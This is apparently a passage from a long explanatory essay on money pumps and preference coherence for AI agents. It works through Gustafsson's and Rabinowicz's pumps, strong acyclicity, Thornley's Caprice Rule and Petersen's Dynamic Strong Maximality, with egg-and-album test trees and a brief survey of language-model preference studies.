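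Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He defends a weaker prediction, that development will push advanced AI towards immunity mostly in situations it is likely to encounter, and above all where somebody is likely to exploit it. This prediction is too weak to support the argument from capability to coherence, since preferences that are safe in common situations may still violate the axioms in rare ones. A designer should also want more immunity than this for an agent that will meet capable adversaries, because they can look for the rare situations.

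### Evidence from language models

Current language models are heavily optimised, so their preferences are a partial test of Bales's prediction. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used language models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps against them. Most other studies look for inconsistencies in models' stated preferences without offering the models trades.

The results of that work conflict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports tests of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on pairwise choices in four areas, such as countries and policies. For each model and area, the researchers fitted a single utility ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average and never less than 88.9% accurate, and the choices also passed checks for transitivity.

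*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports the opposite result from a different test. If a model has one ranking and departs from it only because of random noise, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as the more frequent of those two picks. In every combination of model and dataset, the researchers found violations that such noise could not explain (p < 0.01).

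A model can violate this condition without having cyclic preferences. For example, a model that picks X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time and X over Z only 60% of the time violates it, but still usually picks the higher-ranked option in each comparison. Its majority choices don't form a cycle that a dealer could exploit. This makes the two findings easier to reconcile, since one ranking can predict most of a model's choices while failing to explain how often the model makes them.

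The wording of the questions matters too. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the forced choices that earlier researchers had used, and concluded that those researchers may have overstated how coherent the models were. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The answers departed from this so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

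Models' probability judgments have a similar weakness. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events constructed from stock returns, and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. An adversary could target this weakness, but it concerns the models' beliefs and would exist even if their preferences were perfectly ordered.

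Some evidence suggests that more capable reasoning helps. Ajayi and colleagues found less incoherence in models that had time to reason, and Andrews describes a similar result from Tak and colleagues, who tested models against the axioms of expected utility. But further training doesn't always help. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports few violations of transitivity across ten older Llama models, all from versions with additional training for chat or for following instructions and none from the base models.

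Developers could also train against inconsistency. Andrews proposes penalties that a developer can calculate from a model's answers to invented choice problems, without deciding in advance what the model should prefer. Such a penalty would make circular preferences less common, but it would not show how a model that still has some behaves when it knows every offer in advance. Foresight can limit the damage, as it does for the professor in the dean's original scheme.

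## Testing for unexploitability

The best-known money pump against circular preferences fails if the agent thinks ahead, though such preferences are a natural place to start looking for a forced loss.

Gustafsson's Standard Money Pump is the dean's scheme with only one payment. The professor holds the full professorship, and the dean offers the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship less $20. A professor who treats every offer as the last accepts all three. One who reasons backwards stops after the first trade, as in the dean's original scheme, but here that trade is free, so this professor would pass a test that used no other decision tree.

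Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. In a simplified version, the dean makes three offers in total, but repeats any offer the professor refuses. The professor would accept whatever comes third. Working back from there, they see that refusing the first offer would lead to the associate post, while accepting it would lead through all three trades to the full professorship less $20. They prefer the full professorship, even at that price, so they accept all three offers and pay the $20.

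This pump can fail if the professor believes that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that after one mistake they would make others and end up with the assistant post. Refusing leads to the associate post, which they prefer, so accepting really is a mistake, as they believed. The professor's preferences don't rule this belief out.

### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes the weak point by reversing the order of the offers and ending the trading as soon as the agent accepts one.

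```
node 1: the professor holds full; the dean offers full less $20
 ├─ accept → full less $20
 └─ refuse → node 2: the dean offers associate
              ├─ accept → associate
              └─ refuse → node 3: the dean offers assistant
                           ├─ accept → assistant
                           └─ refuse → full
```

The dean's opening offer looks absurd, since he is asking for $20 in return for nothing. Backward induction makes the professor accept it:

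1. At node 3 the professor would choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. They prefer assistant to full and would accept.
2. At node 2, refusing would therefore lead to the assistant post. They prefer associate to assistant and would accept.
3. At node 1, refusing would therefore lead to the associate post. They prefer the full professorship to the associate post even after paying $20, so they pay.

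By refusing three times, the professor could have kept the same contract for free.

Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the argument doesn't depend on what the professor would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing at node 1 and refusing at node 2 were both rational. The professor would then reach node 3 without having made a mistake, so at node 2 they could expect to take the assistant post at node 3. But they prefer the associate post, so refusing at node 2 would be irrational. So if refusing at node 1 is rational, the professor will take the associate post at node 2. They can foresee this at node 1, and they would rather pay the $20, so refusing at node 1 is irrational too. In 2014, Rabinowicz still thought that nobody could exploit circular preferences with a tree of this kind.

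The same construction works on a cycle of any length. If X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ and the agent holds X₁, the exploiter first offers a soured X₁, then X₂, X₃, and so on up to Xₙ.

The dean can also make the payment as large as he likes by adding more offers at the front. In the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the three posts come round in rotation and each offer costs one cent more than the one after it. The last offer is the assistant post less 1 cent, preceded by the associate post less 2 cents, the full professorship less 3 cents, and so on back to an opening offer of the full professorship less $1,000,000.02. The professor prefers each offer, even at one cent more, to the one they would accept next if they refused it. So they accept the first offer and pay a million dollars, and the dean never has to make the other hundred million or so offers.

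This works only if the cycle holds at every price along the way. That is doubtful for someone earning $5,000 a year, but more plausible for a program whose designer scored money separately from everything else. If the cycle fails at some price, the dean can start the series just below that price.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a pump by Tom Dougherty that a tester can use without knowing how the agent predicts its later choices. The agent starts with one unit of each of three goods that it ranks in a circle, and can swap one unit at a time. The agent prefers making each swap to declining it, whatever it does about the others, but after all three swaps it again has one unit of each good and has paid a fee. The pump assumes that the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has, and that accepting one swap doesn't affect how it chooses later. The pump therefore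 suits a program trading in interchangeable goods better than a professor who can hold only one post.

### Ways out for a circular agent

One defence of the professor is that they could never have got the full professorship for free, given how they would choose later on. Gustafsson accepts this but replies that the circular preferences are the reason. (A professor who resolved to refuse everything and stuck to it would escape, but this is resolute choice, which has problems of its own.)

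The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests a rule called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not pick in a direct choice among the results of all available plans. The professor would never pick the full professorship less $20 when the full professorship was also available, so they refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that this refusal is still irrational, by the argument from the Upfront Money Pump. A designer who only wants the agent to keep its money won't mind that, but Gustafsson also has a pump that takes money from agents who follow the rule.

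Suppose the professor holds a ticket that will give them one of the three posts, each with probability ⅓, and that their preferences between the posts would all survive a payment of $40. The dean offers to take $20 now and leave them alone. If they refuse, he will wait for the draw and then offer them, for $40, the post they prefer to the one they drew. They would accept whatever they drew:

| Post drawn | Post after the trade |
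|---|---|
| full | assistant less $40 |
| associate | full less $40 |
| assistant | associate less $40 |

Refusing now therefore gives the professor a ⅓ chance of each post and costs $40, while accepting gives the same chances and costs $20. Both are worse than keeping the ticket for free, so the professor can't avoid a bad result. Self-regulation then doesn't rule out either choice, and the professor pays the $20.

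### Redescribing the outcomes

The professor might instead object to how we described the outcomes. Perhaps they generally prefer the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, but not when they could have kept the full professorship for free. If "full professorship minus $20, when I could have kept it for free" is a separate outcome that they rank below the associate post, they will turn down the dean's first offer.

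Redescription needs some limit, and Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. John Broome's similar principle distinguishes two outcomes exactly when a rational agent may prefer one to the other. Gustafsson objects that some outcomes may be so different that rationality requires a preferential gap, meaning neither a preference nor indifference between them, and Broome's principle would treat these outcomes as the same. Gustafsson also holds that rationality requires the professor to be indifferent between paying $20 for the post and paying $20 for it when they could have kept it for free. This is the most contestable step, since many people do mind paying for something they could have had for nothing.

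Redescription can also make a pump impossible to build. Maurice, for example, thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and innocent when it is Rome. He prefers staying at home innocently to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. If he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home innocently, he has a cycle even among the more finely described outcomes. But if staying at home innocently means staying at home when Rome is the only alternative, nobody can offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about the cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. If it is possible to turn down mountaineering without being a coward, someone can offer Maurice that choice, and the pump works again.

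Unless the professor also redescribes the associate post, the finer description doesn't prevent a sure loss either. After refusing to pay, they keep their $20 but accept the associate post at node 2, which they rank below the full professorship they started with. A tester doesn't have to decide what rationality requires here. If the agent's choices show that it distinguishes two outcomes, the tester should list them separately and look for preference cycles in the longer list.

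### Strong acyclicity

Avoiding circles of strict preference isn't enough, because a circle can also run through indifference. The condition we need is strong acyclicity, also known as Suzumura consistency. It lies between two more familiar conditions:

- Acyclicity: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁.
- Strong acyclicity: if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.

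Strong acyclicity, as formulated by Suzumura (2003), requires any cycle to consist only of indifference. Transitivity implies strong acyclicity, which implies acyclicity. Strong acyclicity and transitivity differ only for agents with incomplete preferences.

*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) illustrates the difference with a teacher who knows only a range for each student's score.

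| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so she ranks above him. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to, and strong acyclicity doesn't demand it. (One could argue that Ann and Carol are the pair to call equal, and that Bob and Carol are the pair to leave unranked. That ranking is also strongly acyclic and also not transitive.)

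### Drawing the arrows

Strong acyclicity is easy to check for any finite list of options.

1. List the options, including a slightly soured version of each.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y. A strict preference gives one arrow, from the better option to the worse. Indifference gives an arrow each way, and a gap gives none.
3. Sort the options into groups. Two options belong together if you can follow arrows from each to the other, directly or through other options.
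4. Look inside each group for a strict preference. If you find one, the agent fails. If there are none, it passes.

The agent with the egg and the album passes the test. Its arrows run from A+ to A and A−, and from A to A−. No arrow goes to or from B, so every option is in a group of its own.

A second professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but is indifferent between assistant and full. These preferences are acyclic, because assistant is not strictly better than full. But the arrows run from full to associate, from associate to assistant, and from assistant back to full, so all three posts are in one group. The professor fails the test because they strictly prefer full to associate, and both are in that group.

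Gustafsson shows that such a failure is a real weakness by turning the loose circle into a strict one. The second professor would still prefer the full professorship to the associate post if it paid slightly less, say $20 less. Because they are indifferent between the assistant post and the full professorship at its original salary, they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship less $20. They also prefer the associate post to the assistant post, which completes the strict circle. If they start with the full professorship less $20, the dean can use the Upfront Money Pump against them.

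He concedes that this partly assumes what it is meant to prove, because the step from being indifferent between two options to preferring one over a soured version of the other is a special case of transitivity. His alternative uses lotteries. Suppose the professor can have one of three tickets, and a die roll determines which post each ticket gives.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
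| 1 or 2 | full | associate | assistant |
| 3 or 4 | associate | assistant | full |
| 5 or 6 | assistant | full | associate |

Ticket 1 gives the second professor something at least as good as ticket 2 does on every roll, and something better on some. The same holds for ticket 2 against ticket 3 and for ticket 3 against ticket 1. If the professor prefers a ticket that is never worse than another and sometimes better, they strictly prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2, ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1.

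Neither argument assumes completeness, because both use only the comparisons that make up the circle. The agent can have gaps in its preferences elsewhere. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity do assume completeness, so a designer who wants to keep the gaps can accept his case for strong acyclicity without accepting his case for full transitivity.

A tester who mistakes a gap for indifference can wrongly fail an agent. Suppose the agent with the egg and the album sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, and does the same with A− and B. If the tester records both results as indifference, there are arrows both ways between A and B and between B and A−. That puts A and A− in one group, and the agent fails because it prefers A to A−. The tester should have drawn no arrows between B and either A or A−, because a lack of preference that remains after A is soured to A− is a gap.

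### Filling the gaps without contradiction

A designer can also use strong acyclicity to test whether an agent's preferences have a complete and transitive extension, which fills in the gaps while keeping every strict preference and every indifference. Suzumura first proved in 1976 that such an extension exists if and only if the preferences are strongly acyclic, and the result also appears in Bossert and Suzumura's 2010 book on consistency and choice. Szpilrajn had already shown that transitivity is sufficient, and Bossert, in *Suzumura‐consistent relations*, credits Suzumura with finding a weaker condition that is also necessary.

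We can use the arrows to see why this holds for a finite list of options. If a chain X₁ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ ends with Xₙ ≻ X₁, a transitive extension would have to rank X₁ both at least as high as Xₙ and strictly below it, which is impossible. If there is no such chain, the groups from step 3 contain only indifferences and gaps, so we can treat everything within a group as equally good. No circle of arrows runs between different groups, since they would then be one group, so we can list the groups from top to bottom with no arrow pointing upwards. The result is a complete and transitive ranking that respects all the original preferences.

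There is usually more than one such ranking. The egg options must stay in the order A+, A, A−, but the album can go above all three, below all three, between any two neighbours or level with any one of them, which makes seven rankings.

### Why a strongly acyclic agent can't be forced into a loss

Proposition 1 in Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concerns an agent that compares what it holds with what is on offer at each choice, as if no further offers were coming. It chooses by strong maximality, a rule that discards any option worse than another, and then any option indifferent to a discarded one. According to the proposition, if the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic and no chance is involved, no money pump can force it into a loss.

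When the agent gets one offer at a time, the rule compels it to swap only if it strictly prefers the new option. In a series of compelled swaps, it therefore strictly prefers each option to the one before. If it also preferred an option it held earlier to the one it ended up with, its preferences would form a cycle, which strong acyclicity forbids.

The argument takes a little longer if the exploiter can offer several options at once:

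1. Suppose the rule discards H, the option the agent holds. Then the agent strictly prefers something to H, or to an option that a string of indifferences links to H. Either way, a chain of "at least as preferred" comparisons with a strict link in it runs from some option W down to H.
2. If the rule discards W too, the same reasoning leads to an option above W, and so on. This climb can't return to an option it has already passed, because the chain would then close with a strict link in it. There are finitely many options, so the climb ends at one that the rule allows.
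3. At every choice, then, the rule allows the agent to keep H or to take some option above H in such a chain.
4. If the agent always does one of these two things, a chain runs from its final option down to everything it held before. If it strictly preferred an earlier holding to the final one, that preference would close the chain, which is impossible.

So every series of trades leaves the agent at least one allowed path without a sure loss. Bradley proves that strong maximality leaves at least one option in every finite set if and only if the preferences are strongly acyclic. The original professor would have to discard all three posts if offered them at once.

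Petersen deliberately made the agent short-sighted to show that it needs no knowledge of the future to avoid forced losses. But foresight can lead to such losses. If an agent has preferential gaps and reasons backwards by Gustafsson's cautious rule, his Precaution Money Pump forces it to pay, even though its preferences are strongly acyclic. So a tester can't rely on the proposition for an agent that looks ahead, and has to work through the decision tree with the rule the agent uses.

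The proposition also doesn't apply when there are chance nodes. Someone might prefer a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These two preferences contain no cycle, so they pass the arrow test. But they violate independence, and Gustafsson argues that agents who violate independence are open to money pumps too. He therefore rejects Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura's claim that strong acyclicity is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Bradley also writes that strongly acyclic preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps. That is true of forced losses from trades without chance, if the agent chooses as Petersen describes, but not of money pumps in general.

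Even without chance, a short-sighted agent can miss gains. If it holds A−, it has to accept the dealer's offer of A, and so misses the later offer of A+. Its preferences and its way of choosing compel it to miss a dollar, but it is still unexploitable because it hasn't lost anything it had. It can also take a loss it isn't compelled to take, as in the single-souring tree. The arrow test doesn't detect this, because the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic and the loss comes from how it chooses between options it can't compare.

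## Testing for opportunism

A test for opportunism has to examine the agent's choice rule to catch the losses that the arrow test misses. The two small trees with the egg and the album are good trials. In both, the agent starts with A and may swap it for B, the album. The dealer then offers A− in the single-souring tree and A+ in the single-sweetening tree. The agent knows from the start which tree it is in. It fails in the single-souring tree if its rule allows it to end with A−, and in the single-sweetening tree if its rule allows it to end with A. Ending with the album is not a failure in either tree, because the agent ranks nothing above it.

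An agent that picks freely at every gap fails both trials because it may accept a sure loss in the first and pass up a sure gain in the second.

### Refusing whatever is not an improvement

A cautious agent could keep what it has unless a trade is clearly better. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent like this, treating an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents. Each member has its own complete ranking and can veto any trade it considers worse. Two members are enough to produce the gap between the egg and the album. Both like money, but one ranks every egg option above the album, and the other ranks them all below it.

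*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example with the same pattern, in which the agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

The veto rule protects the agent from paying for something it already had. The agent trades only if no member ranks the new option below the old one. So after any number of trades, no member ranks the final option below anything the agent held earlier. In the single-souring tree, the member who favours the egg vetoes the first trade, so the agent keeps A.

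The same member vetoes the first trade in the single-sweetening tree, so the agent keeps A there too. Both members prefer A+ to A, so neither would veto a direct trade of A for A+. The agent misses the dollar because the only way from A to A+ goes through B. Over 1,000 such trees it misses $1,000, twice as much as the agent that tosses a coin.

The veto rule also applies only when the agent can keep what it already has. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the agent must go up to a choice between A− and B or down to a choice between B− and A. Neither branch counts as refusing a trade, so the rule doesn't determine which one to take.

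Wentworth and Lorell expect agents like this to avoid such losses by committing in advance in ways that fill the gaps in their preferences. Thornley replies that they considered only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, and that this rule is short-sighted. Petersen similarly argues, in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the argument assumes a way of choosing that isn't opportunistic and that the agent could choose differently.

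### Thornley's policy

Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, uses the agent's memory. Once the agent has turned down an option X, it never chooses anything it ranks strictly below X.

In the single-souring tree, the agent may still choose either option at node 1. If it accepts the album (B), it has turned down A, so it may not take A− at node 2. Keeping the album instead is no sacrifice by its own preferences, because it has a gap between B and A−. The agent can therefore end up with either A or B.

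Thornley holds that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. He also argues that the policy never requires the agent to change its preferences or act against them, under three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can reason by backward induction.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down X at node 1 and must now choose between Y and Z at node 2.

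1. Suppose the policy makes the agent act against a preference. Then it rules out Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leaves only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
2. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By transitivity, it prefers X to Z.
3. So everything at node 2 is worse than X.
4. But the agent knew the tree and could predict that going to node 2 would leave it with Y or Z. It would have taken X instead, so it would not be at node 2.

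The argument extends to any finite number of options at node 2. Suppose at least one of them is not worse than anything the agent turned down. If the agent prefers another option at node 2, it can move to that one, and repeat this until it prefers no other option there. By transitivity, the option it stops at isn't worse than anything it turned down. So the policy always allows an option that the agent has no reason to reject.

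#### Dropping the assumptions

Without transitivity, the policy can conflict with the agent's preferences. Suppose a professor prefers the full professorship to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant post, but has a gap between full and assistant. They can keep the full professorship, or give it up and choose between the other two. The policy permits giving it up, because the assistant post isn't worse than the full professorship. It then rules out the associate post, which is worse than what they turned down, so they end up with the assistant post even though they prefer the associate post. These preferences pass the arrow test, so a tester has to check separately that strict preference is transitive.

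The policy can become impossible to follow if the agent doesn't know what offers are coming. Suppose the agent swaps its egg for the album, believing that this ends the trading. The dealer then takes back the album and makes the agent choose between the egg with $9 and the egg with $8. Both are worse than the egg with $10, which the agent turned down, so the policy forbids both and the agent has to break it.

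An agent that knows about the second choice but can't reason backwards may end up in the same position, because it doesn't work out that giving up the egg leads to $9 or $8. An agent that did work this out would keep its egg at node 1.

Even with all three assumptions, step 4 requires more care than it seems to when node 1 offers more than one thing to keep. Consider this tree, in which B− is the album and $9:

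```
node 1
 ├─ take A
 ├─ take B
 └─ go on → node 2: choose A− or B−
```

The agent has a gap between A− and B−, so its preferences don't settle which it would choose at node 2. A is better than A−, but there is a gap between A and B−, and B is better than B−, but there is a gap between B and A−. Since neither A nor B is better than both possible outcomes of going on, simple backward induction gives the agent no clear reason to stop. But if it goes on, it will have turned down both A and B, and the policy will forbid it from choosing either A− or B−.

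The agent can avoid this by taking its own policy into account when it looks ahead. It then sees that node 2 contains nothing it could choose, so it takes A or B. Gustafsson's cautious form of backward induction also rules out going on to node 2.

#### Gains still ahead

The policy as worded concerns options the agent has already turned down. At node 1 of the single-sweetening tree, the agent hasn't turned anything down, so the wording allows it to keep A. But Thornley expects an agent that follows the Caprice Rule and sees the second offer coming to make at least the first trade. The rule therefore also needs to forbid settling for an option while the agent can still reach something strictly better. With this addition, the agent ends with A+ or B.

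An agent programmed with only the backward-looking part will pass the first trial and fail the second. An agent that tosses a coin wherever the policy leaves it a choice will keep A in half of the single-sweetening trees, just as it would without the policy.

### Strong maximality

The forward-looking part requires the agent to compare all the results it can still reach. Strong maximality gives it a way to do so. Bradley defines the rule by repeated elimination. For a finite set S of options:

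- E₀ = {X ∈ S : Y ≻ X for some Y ∈ S}
- Eₖ₊₁ = {X ∈ S : X ∼ Y for some Y ∈ Eₖ}
- SM(S) = the options in S that belong to none of E₀, E₁, E₂, …

The first line removes every option that is strictly worse than another. The second removes any option if the agent is indifferent between it and one already removed, and the agent repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove. SM(S) is the set of options that remain. Equivalently, an option survives if neither it nor any option linked to it by a chain of indifferences within S is strictly worse than anything in S.

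Ordinary maximality includes only the first line. Bradley's example of a teacher with one prize to give shows the difference. She ranks Ann above Bob and ranks Bob and Carol equal, but does not rank Ann against Carol.

1. Bob is strictly worse than Ann, so E₀ contains Bob.
2. Carol is indifferent to Bob, so E₁ adds Carol.
3. Ann isn't indifferent to either of them, so nothing else drops out, and SM(S) contains only Ann.

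Ordinary maximality allows the teacher to give the prize to Ann or to Carol. Bradley objects that this treats Bob and Carol differently, though the teacher ranks them equal. He holds that if an agent is indifferent between two options, either both should be permissible or neither should. If the choice were only between Ann and Carol, strong maximality would allow either.

Bradley considers the objection that his rule reintroduces the transitivity of indifference by grouping options that a chain of indifferences connects. He replies that the elimination procedure checks only whether an option is worse than another or indifferent to one already removed. Readers may still feel that the teacher has in effect compared Ann with Carol through Bob.

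The standard rule for complete preferences, which Bradley calls optimality, allows an agent to choose only an option that is at least as good as every alternative. Under this rule, if the egg-and-album agent were offered just A and B, it could choose neither.

Bradley proves that ordinary and strong maximality agree whenever preferences are transitive. The egg-and-album agent's preferences are transitive, so the two rules give the same results for it. Its trial results depend on whether it applies the rule to single offers or to plans.

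If the agent considers only the offer in front of it, it compares A with B at node 1, finds both allowed, and behaves like the agent that picks freely. If it compares plans, it does better in the single-sweetening tree, where the plans lead to A, A+ and B. It rules out A because A+ is better, so it has to accept the first offer and ends with A+ or B.

In the single-souring tree, the plans lead to A, A− and B. This time the rule excludes A−, so the agent may keep A or set out for B. If the agent applies the rule afresh at node 2, it compares only A− and B, since A is no longer available. The rule permits both, so the agent may take A−, which it had ruled out one step earlier.

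The cause is a general feature of choice with gaps. Bradley describes two conditions from the literature on choice:

- Set Contraction: an option that is allowed in a large set is still allowed in any smaller set that contains it.
- Set Expansion: if two options are both allowed in a small set, and one is allowed in a larger set, then so is the other.

Strong maximality satisfies the first condition but can violate the second. A− and B are both allowed when they are the only options, but adding A excludes A− and leaves B allowed. As the agent moves through a tree, it can reach fewer results. Good plans stay allowed, but bad ones can become allowed when the agent can no longer reach the results that excluded them.

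### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's remedy is to keep strong maximality and add a condition about the past. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* he defines Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. According to this rule, a plan is permissible at a node if and only if it meets two conditions:

- (a) It is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node.
- (b) No other plan that is strongly maximal there was previously more choiceworthy.

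Implementing the rule requires an exact definition of "more choiceworthy" in condition (b). The definition below gives the results that Petersen derives for trees without chance. Let SM(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans at node n. Then (b) excludes a plan p if SM(n) contains another plan q and, for some earlier node m, SM(m) contained q but not p. To assess a plan at an earlier node, we add the moves that lead from that node to the present one.

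At node 2 of the single-souring tree, keeping the album and taking A− are both strongly maximal, so both satisfy (a). But at node 1 the plan that leads to B was strongly maximal and the plan that leads to A− was not, so (b) excludes A−. The agent therefore keeps the album, and it can end up only with A or B.

A looser version of (b) would not achieve this. The summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the rule as choosing a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. Taken literally, this permits A−. The only other acceptable plan at node 2 leads to B, which was never better than A−. A was better, but the agent can no longer reach it. A program built on the literal wording would therefore fail the first trial.

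In the single-sweetening tree, the plans that lead to A+ and B are strongly maximal at node 1 and remain so at node 2, so condition (b) excludes neither. The agent accepts the first offer and then takes either option, so it passes this test too. In the Dual-Souring tree, only A and B are strongly maximal at the start. An agent that goes up must choose B, and one that goes down must choose A, so it never ends up with a dollar less than it could have had.

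When no chance is involved, Set Contraction makes the rule simpler to apply, because a plan that is strongly maximal at one node remains so at every later node from which the agent can still carry it out. At any node, the agent can therefore list the strongly maximal plans and find the earliest node at which each was strongly maximal. DSM allows the plans for which that node is earliest. At least one plan must meet this test, so condition (b) never removes every plan.

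That makes DSM easier to follow than Thornley's policy after a mistake. Suppose the agent accidentally continues in the tree where it could have taken A or B. It must now choose between A− and B−, and Thornley's policy forbids both. DSM allows either, because neither was strongly maximal at node 1 and both are now.

The rule also avoids the conflict that intransitive preferences created for Thornley's policy. For the professor with a gap between full and assistant, the only strongly maximal plan at the start is to keep the full professorship. The associate post is ruled out because the full professorship is better, and the assistant post because the associate post is better. Petersen's results apply to this professor because they require strong acyclicity, not transitivity.

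### Why condition (b) is a tie-breaker

Someone who watched the agent only at node 2 of the single-souring tree would see it choose the album over A− every time. On Thornley's behavioural definition, reliably choosing one option over another counts as preferring the first. So DSM might seem to have replaced the gap between A− and B with a preference.

We can check this with a second tree. Suppose the agent starts with B+ (the album and $11) and can either keep it or give it up and choose between A− and B. At the start, the agent rules out B because B+ is better, which leaves B+ and A−. If it gives up B+, condition (b) excludes B at the second choice, so it takes A−.

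| What the agent could have kept | Last choice | What DSM allows |
|---|---|---|
| A (the egg and $10) | A− or B | B |
| B+ (the album and $11) | A− or B | A− |
| nothing else | A− or B | either |

No fixed preference between A− and B could produce all three rows. The agent still has a gap between them, and the rule uses the earlier options to choose. Condition (b) applies only to plans that satisfy (a), so it never makes the agent choose something it ranks below another available option. Petersen describes it as a partial tie-breaking rule. It is partial because it often leaves several plans, as in the single-sweetening tree, and the agent can pick any of them.

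A single history can make a gap look like a preference, so a tester checking for a gap should offer the agent the same two options after different histories. Critics of Petersen reply that for some purposes only the actual behaviour matters. This objection is relevant to whether rules like DSM fill an agent's gaps in practice.

Both DSM and Thornley's policy let a choice depend on options that are no longer available, which resembles the sunk cost fallacy. However, *Choices without preferences* (2025) includes the sunk cost effect among the apparent anomalies that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences helps explain.

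### The rules side by side

The next table lists the possible endings under each rule. The money columns are for an agent that tosses a fair coin wherever its rule leaves two branches open and goes through each tree 1,000 times.

| Rule | Endings, single-souring | Average loss | Endings, single-sweetening | Average missed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking freely at each gap | A, A−, B | $250 | A, A+, B | $500 |
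| Veto rule | A | $0 | A | $1,000 |
| Thornley's policy, looking back only | A, B | $0 | A, A+, B | $500 |
| Thornley's policy, looking ahead as well | A, B | $0 | A+, B | $0 |
| Strong maximality, applied afresh to plans | A, A−, B | $250 | A+, B | $0 |
| DSM | A, B | $0 | A+, B | $0 |

The veto rule and strong maximality each pass one trial and fail the other, so a tester needs both trees. The type of failure also suggests what to fix, since an agent that ends with A− is ignoring what it gave up and one that ends with A is ignoring what it could still reach.

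A tester who can't inspect the rule has to infer it from repeated runs. A coin-tossing agent takes A− in a quarter of the single-souring runs, so it would pass 10 runs about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) and 16 runs about 1% of the time. An agent that takes A− in only 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs, and the tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the agent treats each one as a separate problem. If the agent knows at the outset that more runs are coming, the runs form one large tree whose endings are collections of eggs, albums and dollars. The tester then has to know how the agent compares those collections. An agent might reasonably end one run with A− as part of a plan that leads to a better result in the next.

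### Sufficient conditions

An agent is opportunistic if its preferences are strongly acyclic, it knows the tree, the tree has no chance nodes and it chooses plans by DSM. At the start it can adopt only a strongly maximal plan, which never leads to a result worse than another available one. That plan remains strongly maximal at later nodes, and DSM lets the agent switch only to plans that were also strongly maximal at the start. Petersen proves further guarantees for agents that plan in different ways, including some for trees with chance nodes.

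These conditions are sufficient for opportunism. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* does not show that they are necessary, and an agent can sometimes be opportunistic without fully meeting them.

Strong maximality can be stricter than opportunism requires. The teacher violates it if she gives the prize to Carol, but she hasn't accepted a sure loss or missed a sure gain, because she doesn't rank Carol below Ann or Bob. An agent with strongly acyclic preferences could use ordinary maximality in both conditions and still be opportunistic in trees without chance. The case for the stricter rule depends on Bradley's principle that an agent should treat equally ranked options alike.

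An agent can also pass both trials without looking back. Suppose it always aims for the album if it can get it, and otherwise for the egg, taking as much money as possible with either. It ends with B in both trees. It doesn't need condition (b), because its fixed order of priority leads it to the same kind of result at every node. The drawback is that it never takes an egg when it could have an album, regardless of how its designer intended it to treat the two.

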